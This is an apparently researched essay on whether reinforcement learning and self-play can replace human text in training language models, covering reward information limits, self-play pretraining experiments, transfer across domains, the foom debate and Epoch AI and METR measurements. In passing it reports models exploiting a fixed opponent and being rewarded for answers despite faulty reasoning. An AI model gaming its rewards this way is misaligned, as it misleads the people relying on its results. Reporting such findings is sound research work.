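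Short runs may not reveal a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues compared this curve with a simpler formula, in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of points. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. When the researchers nearly doubled the computing, their maths-only run stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the run with maths and programming levelled off. They also note that in April 2026 Meta reported steady gains of the simpler kind for its model Muse Spark. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so such gains must eventually slow, but perhaps not within the range a developer has tested.

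### How much a reward can teach

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argues that RL yields little information for the computing it uses, especially on long tasks. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If the reward only says whether an attempt succeeded, and the model succeeds with probability p, one attempt provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, when p is one half. At p = 2% it is 0.14 bits, and at p = 0.1% about 0.01.

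In pretraining, every token provides information. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 provides 3 bits, so 16,000 such tokens provide 48,000 bits. An attempt at a hard maths problem can also run to 16,000 tokens, but the reward at the end provides no more than 1 bit. The limit is the same for a large program that takes a million tokens to write. Long tasks also tend to have low success rates, which reduces the information further. If the success rate is 0.1%, eight attempts at the same task will all fail 99% of the time, and a method like GRPO then has no success to compare the failures with.

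One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in web text concern details such as the spelling of a surname or the price of a second-hand car, whereas the reward concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve. Besides, making an existing ability reliable doesn't take many bits. Moving a model from a 2% success rate on a problem to nearly 100% takes log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits. The same habits help with many problems, so the model doesn't need to learn these bits separately for each one.

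Developers can also get more feedback from each attempt. AlphaGo Zero learned from the move probabilities its search produced at every position, as well as from the final result. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct intermediate steps improved accuracy and reduced the number of answers rewarded despite faulty reasoning. But this requires a way to check those steps, which is much easier to provide for artificial word problems than for a business plan.

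These replies work best where the model already has most of what it needs. Teaching it thousands of unfamiliar facts through success and failure alone would be very inefficient, so Ord's objection still applies there. RL is therefore a poor replacement for human text as a source of knowledge, even where it works well for improving the starting policy.

Ord raised a related concern about running costs in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Developers have increasingly improved results by letting models write long reasoning before they answer. He estimates that a developer who uses longer reasoning in place of a tenfold increase in pretraining pays about ten times as much every time somebody uses the model. In his example, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on a puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes. He expects such costs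 to fall over time.

RL can also lower running costs when it replaces repeated attempts. In the example with the table, the base model needs about 46 attempts to solve as many problems as the trained model solves in a few, and someone still has to pick out the right answer. A developer pays for the training once, and every user then avoids most of those attempts.

### What developers have disclosed

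Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

RL can grow this quickly only while it is a small part of the total. If a developer started from R1-Zero's share and kept pretraining the same, a tenfold increase would bring RL to 37.5% of the pretraining budget. A second tenfold increase would bring it to 375%, and the developer would need new computing capacity for nearly all of it.

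These figures leave out the resources needed to build *training environments*, which consist of the tasks, the software the model acts in and the verifier that scores it. For AlphaProof, translating the training problems into Lean took more computing than the main RL phase, even though people had already written the problems and Lean could check the proofs. To train a model on office work, a developer may have to build working copies of the software, invent realistic assignments and find a way to score the results.

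A developer can save money by reusing the same tasks. Khatri and colleagues, for example, used additional RL computing to make more passes over the same set of about 53,000 maths problems. But repetition eventually stops improving accuracy on new problems. In Chen and colleagues' 20-pass run, that accuracy stayed at around 72% after the fifth pass, while success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%. Further gains from RL then require new tasks as well as more computing. The composition experiments suggest that those tasks should require several skills at once, which usually makes them more expensive to build and check.

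## Whether skills learned without human text carry over to other tasks

Premise 4 is that the abilities a model learns from self-generated data are general. This can mean that a model copes with new tasks in the domain where it practised, as the XLand agent AdA did with games whose rules it had to discover. It can also mean that practice on problems with checkable answers improves work that no program can check, such as writing a condolence letter, or that training on data that contains no language makes a model better at predicting language.

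AdA and the experiments on combining string functions show transfer to closely related tasks. Silver and Sutton expect self-taught agents to be as broad as today's language models, which would require much wider transfer. The cleanest evidence on wider transfer comes from tests on language, because researchers can train a model from scratch on data they control completely and then measure how well it predicts text.

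### Pretraining on self-written programs

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained two networks together, both from scratch. A *generator* writes short computer programs, a simulated machine runs them, and a *learner* predicts the output one byte at a time. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and every computer file is a string of bytes.)

The machine has eight basic instructions, which move along a row of cells, add or subtract 1, repeat a loop, read a random byte or print one. It is a *universal Turing machine*, meaning that it could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. For example, the program

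```
+[.++]
```

adds 1 to an empty cell, then keeps printing the cell and adding 2, so its output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs, so even a generator with random weights produces usable programs. Cowsik and colleagues also added ten shortcuts for combinations that human programmers often use, such as clearing a cell.

An early idea was to reward the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. Difficulty can work as a reward for theorems because a proof shows that the problem was solvable, but no comparable check shows that a string of bytes is predictable. The easiest way to make a string harder to predict is to mix in random bytes, so the generator would fill the training data with noise.

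They rewarded *learning progress* instead. The procedure compares the learner's current weights with its weights from halfway back through training, which gives the direction in which the learner has been moving. It then calculates how training on a new sequence would push the weights. The reward is

|Σ gᵢ · Pᵢ · Δᵢ|,

where gᵢ is the push on weight i, Δᵢ is the distance that weight has moved, and Pᵢ adjusts for the size of the steps it normally takes. If the learner has mastered a sequence, the pushes are close to zero. Random bytes push hard, but in directions unrelated to the learner's progress, so the terms mostly cancel out. The sum is large when a sequence is still unfamiliar but builds on patterns the learner has been picking up.

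Cowsik and colleagues tested this reward by training learners with 1 million parameters under several variants and measuring their loss on natural data. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible byte values gives a loss of 8 bits per byte.

| Reward for the generator | Loss on web text | Loss on images |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 5.34 | 5.96 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 7.14 |
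| None (random programs, no generator) | 7.75 | 7.83 |
| Learning progress with the sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 |

Shuffled rewards contain no information about which programs were useful, yet about three-quarters of the gain over random programs remained on text, and over a third on images. This may be because the system also mutates and replays old programs, and keeps an archive of programs that vary in length and in how deeply their loops are nested. The learning-progress reward clearly helps, but it accounts for only part of the gain.

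### Predicting text, images and sound

Cowsik and colleagues then trained learners of several sizes, on up to 34 billion bytes of program output. They tested them on text, images, audio, music, DNA, computer code and formal mathematics without training them on any of it. In each case the loss fell along a power law,

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that more computing can't lower, and b determines how quickly the loss approaches that floor. They compared b with published values for models trained directly on the same kind of data.

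| Data | b after self-play | b after training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

With b at 0.123, ten times the computing removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor, compared with 10% to 20% for training on real text. But each rate is relative to a different floor, and self-play's floor on text may be far higher. The loss of 5.34 bits in the small-model experiment is poor, since a predictor based only on how often each character occurs in English would have a loss of roughly 4.5 bits. The rates are also rough, since storing the images' colour values in a different order changed b from 0.145 to 0.066.

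Some of the improvement probably comes from very simple patterns. The DNA data uses only eight of the 256 byte values, the four bases in upper and lower case. A learner that predicts only those eight values, with equal probability, needs 3 bits per symbol, and the learner trained on random programs scored 3.02. Upper and lower case also come in long runs, and a learner that uses this pattern as well needs little more than 2 bits. The self-play learner could therefore have reached its score of 2.29 without learning anything about biology.

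Self-play was still much better than the alternatives at finding useful patterns. When Cowsik and colleagues drew programs at random from the same language, the learner improved far more slowly as computing increased. They found none that printed Fibonacci numbers, powers, or quadratic or cubic sequences among 164 million random programs. The generator had found all of these within 512 rounds of about a thousand new programs each. New learners predicted natural data better when trained on the generator's later programs than on its earlier ones. The later programs' output also had higher epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues proposed.

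An artificial grammar builds sequences from nested parts, much as a sentence contains phrases that contain words. Training on sequences from random grammars gave better predictions of text and code than self-play did, but worse predictions of images, music and audio. At least at this scale, a designer who knows that language is nested can therefore still get better results on language than self-play does by building nesting into the training data.

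The self-play learner also showed *in-context learning*, which means picking up a rule from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. It became almost perfect at reversing strings and looking up values in a list of pairs. When adding two bytes, it first copied earlier numbers, then became less certain. It began to get the lower half of the sum's binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper half by about the eighth. Learners trained on random programs showed little in-context learning, and those trained on grammars were good only at looking up values.

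The largest model in these experiments has 24.4 million parameters, about a fifth as many as OPT-125m, which Shumailov and colleagues used to study model collapse. Natural data also influenced the method, because Cowsik and colleagues chose the learning rate, the batch size and two other settings based on the loss on web text and DNA. Four settings can't convey how English words are spelled, but tuning them this way can make the results on text and DNA look somewhat better than a developer without natural data could achieve. This objection applies less to the results on images and audio.

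### Could such a model know the capital of France?

To explain why program output helps with natural data, Cowsik and colleagues distinguish two things that a model learns from ordinary pretraining. *Universal structure* consists of patterns that recur in many kinds of data, such as copying, nesting and recursion (applying a rule to its own results). *Contingent information* consists of facts about one particular world. They write the loss as

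L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D_c the amount of contingent information and D_u the amount of universal structure available to the model. Self-play can increase D_u without limit but leaves D_c unchanged. The term with B therefore stays the same however long training runs, which raises the floor.

If a self-play learner is asked to complete "The capital of France is", its answer can't depend on which city is the capital. If the French government sat in Lyon, the generator would have written the same programs, and the learner would have ended up with the same weights and given the same answer. More computing doesn't help, because some program prints the sentence with "Paris" at the end, another prints it with "Lyon", and nothing in the reward favours the true one.

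The learner might still manage the task if the input contained the fact. Given a list of countries and capitals followed by "France", it could find the matching pair and copy "Paris", just as it looks up values in other lists, because the skill doesn't depend on what the entries happen to be.

Many skills combine universal structure with human conventions. A program can multiply correctly without any facts about the world, but the "×" sign, English spelling and English word order are conventions. A model that had learned only universal structure would therefore have to learn English from human text, along with all the facts people have written in it.

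Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from natural data, because the power laws fall at similar rates. This evidence is weak because two models can improve at similar rates while learning different things, and the measured rates vary a good deal. Training a model on artificial data first and then checking how much human text it still needs provides more direct evidence.

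### A head start on human text

Bracket sequences are among the simplest artificial data that help models learn language. In the sentence "the keys that my neighbour lost are here", the verb "are" has to match "keys" across the clause in between, much as a closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 30 million tokens of matched brackets, whose pairs could cross, as in ([)], and then on web text. The model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model trained without the brackets reached after 1.63 billion. This saved a third of the tokens, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

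Hu and colleagues ran several controls with a smaller model. Training on random strings made it worse at predicting text, so not just any extra training helps. Repeating strings, such as 123123, didn't help either. Bracket strings with the same short-range statistics but no matching rule helped less than properly matched ones, and too much bracket training did harm.

They also looked at the model's attention heads, which relate each token to earlier ones. After the model had trained on text, removing the heads that mattered little for brackets did less damage than removing the same number at random, so the model was still using what it had learned from brackets. The model got better at judging grammar overall but worse on some constructions.

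The billion-parameter model was trained on less than a tenth of the text that would be efficient for its size, so the saving might be smaller with a normal amount. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used efficient amounts of text for models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters. The artificial data came from cellular automata whose rule is a small neural network. Starting with 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6% and sped up training by up to 1.6 times. It also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text.

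Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random characters through neural networks with random weights and trained a model on the output. This output is gibberish, but some characters and sequences recur predictably. Without training on real data, the model predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code better than a standard method that counts which characters have followed which in the passage so far. Larger models did better.

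But Bloem's model failed at some very simple tasks, such as predicting six random binary digits followed by the same six in reverse, where the first six determine the last six. He acknowledges that a truly universal predictor should find such tasks easy.

When Bloem went on to train the model on Wikipedia or on the source code of Linux, it learned faster than a model with random weights, but both ended up at about the same loss. Cowsik and colleagues saw much the same when they trained their largest self-play learner on natural data. It needed 320 million tokens of recorded sounds instead of 496 million, and 421 million tokens of images instead of 588 million, but its lead in loss had shrunk considerably by the end. (Both comparisons leave out the cost of generating and training on the artificial data.)

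Artificial data has therefore mostly helped models learn faster, with much less evidence that it improves their final performance. If models need one-third less human text, the existing stock goes 1.5 times as far. With training sets growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, it would run out about five months later.

### From simple games to mathematics

A pretrained model already has facts about the world, so self-play might teach it to use them better. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three text-based games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a simple trading game. The models reasoned in writing before each move and were rewarded only for winning. Liu and colleagues then gave them six maths tests, a graduate-level science test and a broad test of knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000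 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to habits of reasoning that carry over from games, such as working through cases one at a time. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the models' reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. Expected value, the average gain from a bet, appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, presumably because fewer maths problems need it. Liu and colleagues also cite ViGaL, an earlier project in which RL on visual games improved mathematical reasoning.

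The games can't have taught the models much of what the tests cover. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 47.2 to 58.5 on the knowledge test, even though noughts and crosses contains no chemistry or law. Training on the poker game alone raised its overall average to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games did. The model must already have had most of the knowledge and methods it needed, which leaves open what the games changed.

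The games may mainly have taught base models to state an answer in the form the grader expects. In one failed version of the training, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only its move, in the "boxed" notation that maths tests commonly require for final answers. The games therefore gave practice in the format of the tests.

Results from the games support the same conclusion. Against a Gemini model, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of games of Pig Dice, which was not among the training games. Even a bad strategy should win a dice game more often than that, so the model probably failed to make valid moves. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 97.6%. Across six games, the base model won 18.7%, the instruction-tuned model 57.6% and the self-play model 59.5%. Self-play thus improved the base model about as much as ordinary post-training does. The two models in the table that had already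 been through post-training gained only 1.4 to 2 points from self-play.

Learning the answer format probably doesn't explain all of the gain from self-play. Imitating expert games should teach much the same format, but it improved Qwen3-4B-Base just over half as much as self-play did. Training against an opponent that moved at random didn't improve reasoning. This is a useful control because other researchers have found that even meaningless rewards can strengthen helpful habits in some models. Training against a fixed Gemini opponent helped at first, but the gains stopped once the model had learned to exploit it. A cleaner test would teach the base model the answer format without any games, then measure how much self-play adds.

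### From mathematics and code to other subjects

Developers do most RL with verifiable rewards on maths and code, so they need to know whether it helps with other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by RL on 47,000 maths examples improved at maths and also improved somewhat on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning. Models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning. RL changed the probabilities of only a few relevant tokens, while imitation also changed those of many irrelevant ones.

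Cheng and colleagues reused maths problems from that project and got more mixed results. The same RL training had opposite effects on their Qwen and Gemma models in many tasks outside maths. Adding programming problems improved Qwen's programming but not its performance on all other tasks. Training models to imitate solutions was usually worse than RL for skills outside maths. Gemma declined on every kind of non-maths task after learning from a larger Qwen model's solutions, though the Qwen model trained by imitation beat the RL models on graduate-level science questions.

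They explain the mixed results with a simplified model in which RL changes how often a language model chooses each strategy. Suppose that on a new kind of question, the language model uses algebra in 50% of attempts, works through cases in 30% and makes a rough estimate in 20%. The maths training rewards algebra and casework equally and never rewards estimates. After long training, estimates disappear and the other two keep their relative shares, so casework rises to 30/80, or 37.5%. The language model therefore improves if the new question needs casework, but if it needs an estimate, success falls from 20% to zero. Whether RL helps depends on the training problems, the base model's habits and what the new task requires.

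Pretraining also seems to matter for transfer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that RL on other subjects substantially improved performance in maths, code and science, which pretraining covers well. The paper takes this as a sign that RL mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. Scores rose consistently on easier tests, but little or not at all on harder ones, including AIME problems and ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles.

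There is much less evidence about work that no program can check, since even benchmarks for tasks outside reasoning need some rule for scoring answers. A model might become better at planning a letter because it has learned to consider several cases before committing to one. It might equally lose the strategies that good letters need, as in the example with estimates, because maths training doesn't reward them. A direct test would be to train a model by RL on maths and code alone, then ask readers to compare its letters or business plans with the base model's without knowing which model wrote which. Both models would first need the same training in following instructions, or readers might simply prefer the better formatting.

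## Whether such training would speed up progress

Premise 5 is that AI progress would speed up once models learn largely from data they generate themselves. Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 8 points a year. If it keeps rising at that rate, progress is in the *gradual regime*, even if the gains now come from self-play instead of human text. If the rate rises to 15 points a year and stays there, progress is in a *faster regime*. If a single new system scores 80 points more than the previous best, that is a *discontinuity*, equal to ten years of progress at the original rate.

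| Points gained | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual regime | 8 | 40 | 80 |
| Faster regime | 15 | 75 | 150 |
| Discontinuity at the start, then 8 a year | 88 | 120 | 160 |

The faster regime and the discontinuity reach almost the same point after ten years, but with the discontinuity, half of the change arrives in one release.

Self-generated data could also be very important without speeding up progress. If human text runs short, such data may only keep progress going at its previous rate, which is roughly what Forethought thinks RL did in 2025.

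### The argument from Go

People who expect a large speed-up often base their argument on the imitation ceiling and the history of Go. Imitation should bring smaller gains near the level of the best human work. AI can learn skills beyond that level from games because, as Toby Ord notes in his interview with 80,000 Hours, games provide an objective rating of very good play. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman Go in three days. If researchers found an equally good reward for science or engineering, AI might pass human experts there just as quickly.

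In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) used the program as evidence in a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI system's abilities.) Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had argued that a system able to improve its own design could gain ability extremely fast. Hanson expected ability to depend more on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, so that no single project would get far ahead of the rest.

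AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, and played better without it. It was also simpler than the original AlphaGo, with one neural network instead of two, and it needed no components from a wider market. Yudkowsky added that in about two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any professional, although none of these programs redesigned itself.

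Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system that suits self-play, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. But human players also had all the information they needed about Go, and they still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. Anyone who expects the real world to hold AI back must therefore assume that the world contains facts that even a very fast thinker can't learn quickly. He wanted people to state that assumption openly and look for evidence against it.

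Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could outdo the rest of the world at tasks spanning the whole economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and they had not brought AI close to the breadth of human ability. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Useful software mostly combines simple tools in complicated ways, and programmers spend most of their effort managing that complexity. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his view.

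Language models have since provided some support for each of them. Next-token prediction is a fairly simple method, yet it produces models that can discuss law, chemistry and poetry. Ord estimates that they are thousands of times more general than AlphaZero, which could play three games. This is some evidence against Hanson's view that breadth would require a lot of specialised detail. But the models got their breadth from human text, which is the kind of accumulated knowledge Hanson had stressed. AlphaGo Zero had done without it, but nobody has yet produced anything comparably broad through self-play alone.

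### Days in one run, decades across programs

*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015), written before AlphaGo, looked at how long game programs had taken to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Chess programs took about four decades and backgammon programs about two, while Go and poker programs were also improving gradually. Grace found fast progress through this range mostly in easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic.

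Later estimates from AI Impacts are similar. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, a real-time war game.

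These figures are consistent with AlphaGo Zero's three days, which were only the time the program spent learning once its design was finished. People needed the 30 years to invent programs that good.

AlphaGo Zero passed through the whole range of human skill in days of self-play, but it raised the strength of the best available program only from one superhuman level to a higher one. AlphaGo Master was already superhuman when DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 rating points. People outside DeepMind were affected by that increase, not by AlphaGo Zero's progress from beginner level during training.

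Go programs had already moved quickly through the last part of the human range. The program Zen had reached 5 dan, the level of a strong amateur, by 2011. AlphaGo beat the professional player Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes AlphaGo as a pretty big leap after mostly gradual progress. This is the strongest evidence for a discontinuity in Go, though this version of AlphaGo had first learned from human games.

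Training time is also a poor measure of how wide the range of human skill is. Between the 15th and 40th hours of AlphaGo Zero's first run, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly that of the 1,000th-best human player, to about 4,000, somewhat above that of the best. That took less than a threefold increase in computing, but DeepMind had chosen the settings for the final result. A developer who wanted only a 2,400-rated program could have trained a smaller network with less computing, so the real gap in computing between the two levels is larger. One rough estimate is that a program needs 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. If a developer's computing grows fivefold a year, as training computation has recently, that increase takes about 2 to 3.5 years.

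A developer with a lot of unused computing power could make the same increase at once. AI could also go from beginner level to the best human level faster if general AI gained more from each increase than game programs did. Chess programs improve by 30 to 60 rating points with each doubling of hardware. Grace's very rough calculation for human brains, based on the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, gives about 300 points per doubling. A chess beginner has a rating of around 800, and the best human player ever reached 2,882. A program would need about 35 doublings to close that gap at 60 points per doubling, and seven at 300. Grace treats it as an open question whether AI will resemble human intelligence in this respect.

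### If a general system could keep learning

A group of mathematicians working for a month with only pens and paper would learn more mathematics without any new data, and the longer they worked, the more they would learn. AlphaZero also improved with longer training in this way. Language models mostly don't, because they learn less from each further pass over the same text, and working something out in a conversation doesn't change their weights.

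Progress could jump discontinuously if somebody got this kind of autonomous learning to work stably in a language model or a similarly general system. The gains would not be limited to one game or subject. They might also come quickly, since AlphaZero was among the first working systems of its type and became superhuman within days.

Critics reply that this scenario needs an unlikely sequence of events. Researchers would have to search for years without finding even a mediocre method, and then find an excellent one. Meanwhile, developers would have kept building data centres, so they could suddenly apply perhaps 100 times more computing to the new method than it needed to be useful. If researchers find a mediocre method first, developers will combine it with pretraining and improve it year by year, and progress will be gradual or somewhat faster. The same is true of any new algorithm, so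 the critics see no special reason to expect a jump from autonomous learning.

Defenders of the scenario think this underestimates how inefficient pretraining is. Someone with a week to come up with a good AI experiment could read papers in random order, spending exactly one second on each word, or could choose what to read, reread difficult passages and stop to think. Almost anyone would make far more progress the second way, and pretraining is much closer to the first.

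The critics accept this comparison for people, and they agree that an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person, from as much data as models get today, would change everything very quickly. At one token per second, 10 trillion tokens is about 317,000 years of experience. But they expect developers to approach that efficiency in steps, and they think autonomous learning would currently need more computing than pretraining for the same gain, perhaps five times as much.

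Whether such training would speed up progress depends heavily on whether the parts of a better method are useful by themselves. Evolution built the human brain through many small changes, each of which had to be useful at the time, so incomplete versions of whatever makes people good at learning probably work too. On the other hand, someone copying a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

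The self-play systems for language models fit the critics' account better. Absolute Zero and R-Zero produced moderate gains and then levelled off or stopped, so weak versions of autonomous learning have arrived well before any strong one. These systems also need a verifier more reliable than the solver, which is much easier to provide for proofs and code than for business plans. If that remains true, progress will probably come to one kind of work at a time.

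Waiting for results would slow down even a very capable researcher. Suppose a person takes a week to choose an experiment with a 50% chance of success, while an AI system takes an hour to choose one with a 75% chance. Each experiment is a training run that lasts three weeks. Working on one experiment at a time, the person succeeds about once every 56 days and the AI system about once every 28, which is only twice as often. Running many experiments at once would help, though each one needs its own computing power.

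### What the measurements show

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. In its newsletter, Epoch AI puts the increase at about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 afterwards, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

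The change came at roughly the same time as *reasoning models*, which developers train by RL to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In an analysis from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, while models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

By the definitions above, this is a faster regime, and it had lasted for about two years. There was also a small jump. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142, while the best model without long reasoning at the time, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 134. The eight-point difference equals about a year of progress at the old rate, though each score is uncertain by several points.

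No company has stayed far ahead either. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024. A typical leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, and new leaders have come more quickly but with smaller improvements over the last. So far, this is what Hanson would have expected.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the speed-up more carefully. It fits eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date, to the early part of each of four datasets, and checks how well each curve predicts the following six months. The datasets are the capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, METR's time horizon and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. On the first three, the best predictions came from a pair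 of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the data don't rule out further acceleration. WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures mostly cover maths and programming, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI's analysts warn that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

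The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI finds that the horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. A doubling time of seven months, for example, would fall to five. According to a summary by Globaia, the horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, or about 15 doublings in seven years.

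METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, so the latest values can't show whether the trend has changed again. The trend also looks different depending on the graph's scale. Going from 8 hours to 16 adds as many hours as all the earlier doublings combined, even if the doubling time hasn't changed. A graph in hours therefore looks like an explosion, while a graph that gives every doubling the same height shows a fairly steady rise with a bend in 2024.

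Epoch AI's index also provides a rough test of the claim that imitation slows down near human level. Ord refers to press reports that OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much computing as GPT-4, and he thinks that returns from pretraining fell off at around that point. He adds that this is hard to measure and that not everyone agrees. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and GPT-4 scored 126 almost two years earlier, a gain of about 6 points a year. So progress without long reasoning seems to have slowed a little from the earlier 8 points a year, but it has not stopped. (Better post-training probably accounts for part of GPT-4.5's gain, so pretraining alone may have slowed more.)

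### Other reasons for a faster trend

Even a lasting speed-up doesn't prove that self-generated data caused it. The index started to rise faster about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so something else may have contributed, although the fitted date is only approximate.

Around the same time, developers began to let models use much more computing for each answer. A model that reasons for 100 times longer can score higher even if training has taught it nothing new. If much of the gain came from extra attempts and tools, that could explain the lack of a speed-up on WeirdML, though Epoch AI suggests that the cause may be a lack of RL on such tasks. The effects of longer reasoning and RL are also hard to separate because, as Ord points out, models lose coherence when they reason at greater length unless developers use RL to train them to maintain it.

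If longer reasoning explains much of the speed-up, AI's effects on the world may lag behind its test scores. Ord imagines a developer who uses longer reasoning alone to make up for two missing generations of pretraining, each worth a 100-fold increase in computing. An hour of work that might have cost a dollar would cost $10,000, and few people would pay for it at first. More people would pay as the price fell to $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000, so a sudden jump in what AI can do would reach most users gradually.

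Developers have also had more money to spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue pays for the computing power used to train better models, which bring in more revenue. But revenue growth picked up mostly after the index had started to rise faster, and the index then kept rising at about the same rate while revenue growth kept increasing. Spending may have helped sustain the faster trend, especially if each further point costs more than the last, but it is a less convincing explanation of how the trend began.

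AI systems may also be speeding up the research that produces their successors. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating this research could compress many years of progress into months. That would be much closer to a discontinuity than anything on record. Such a speedup wouldn't depend on self-generated training data, since an automated researcher could just as well find better ways to use human text.

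It is hard for outsiders to establish how far this has gone. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the effect of AI on Anthropic's research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and pointed to its own earlier finding that people judge such effects poorly. It also thought that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it can do all of the work.

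In November 2026 METR published its own assessment, which Globaia summarises. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, but said the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which included models it had not released. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable. The estimate is important evidence of faster progress at one company, but it gives little indication of how much RL or self-play contributed.

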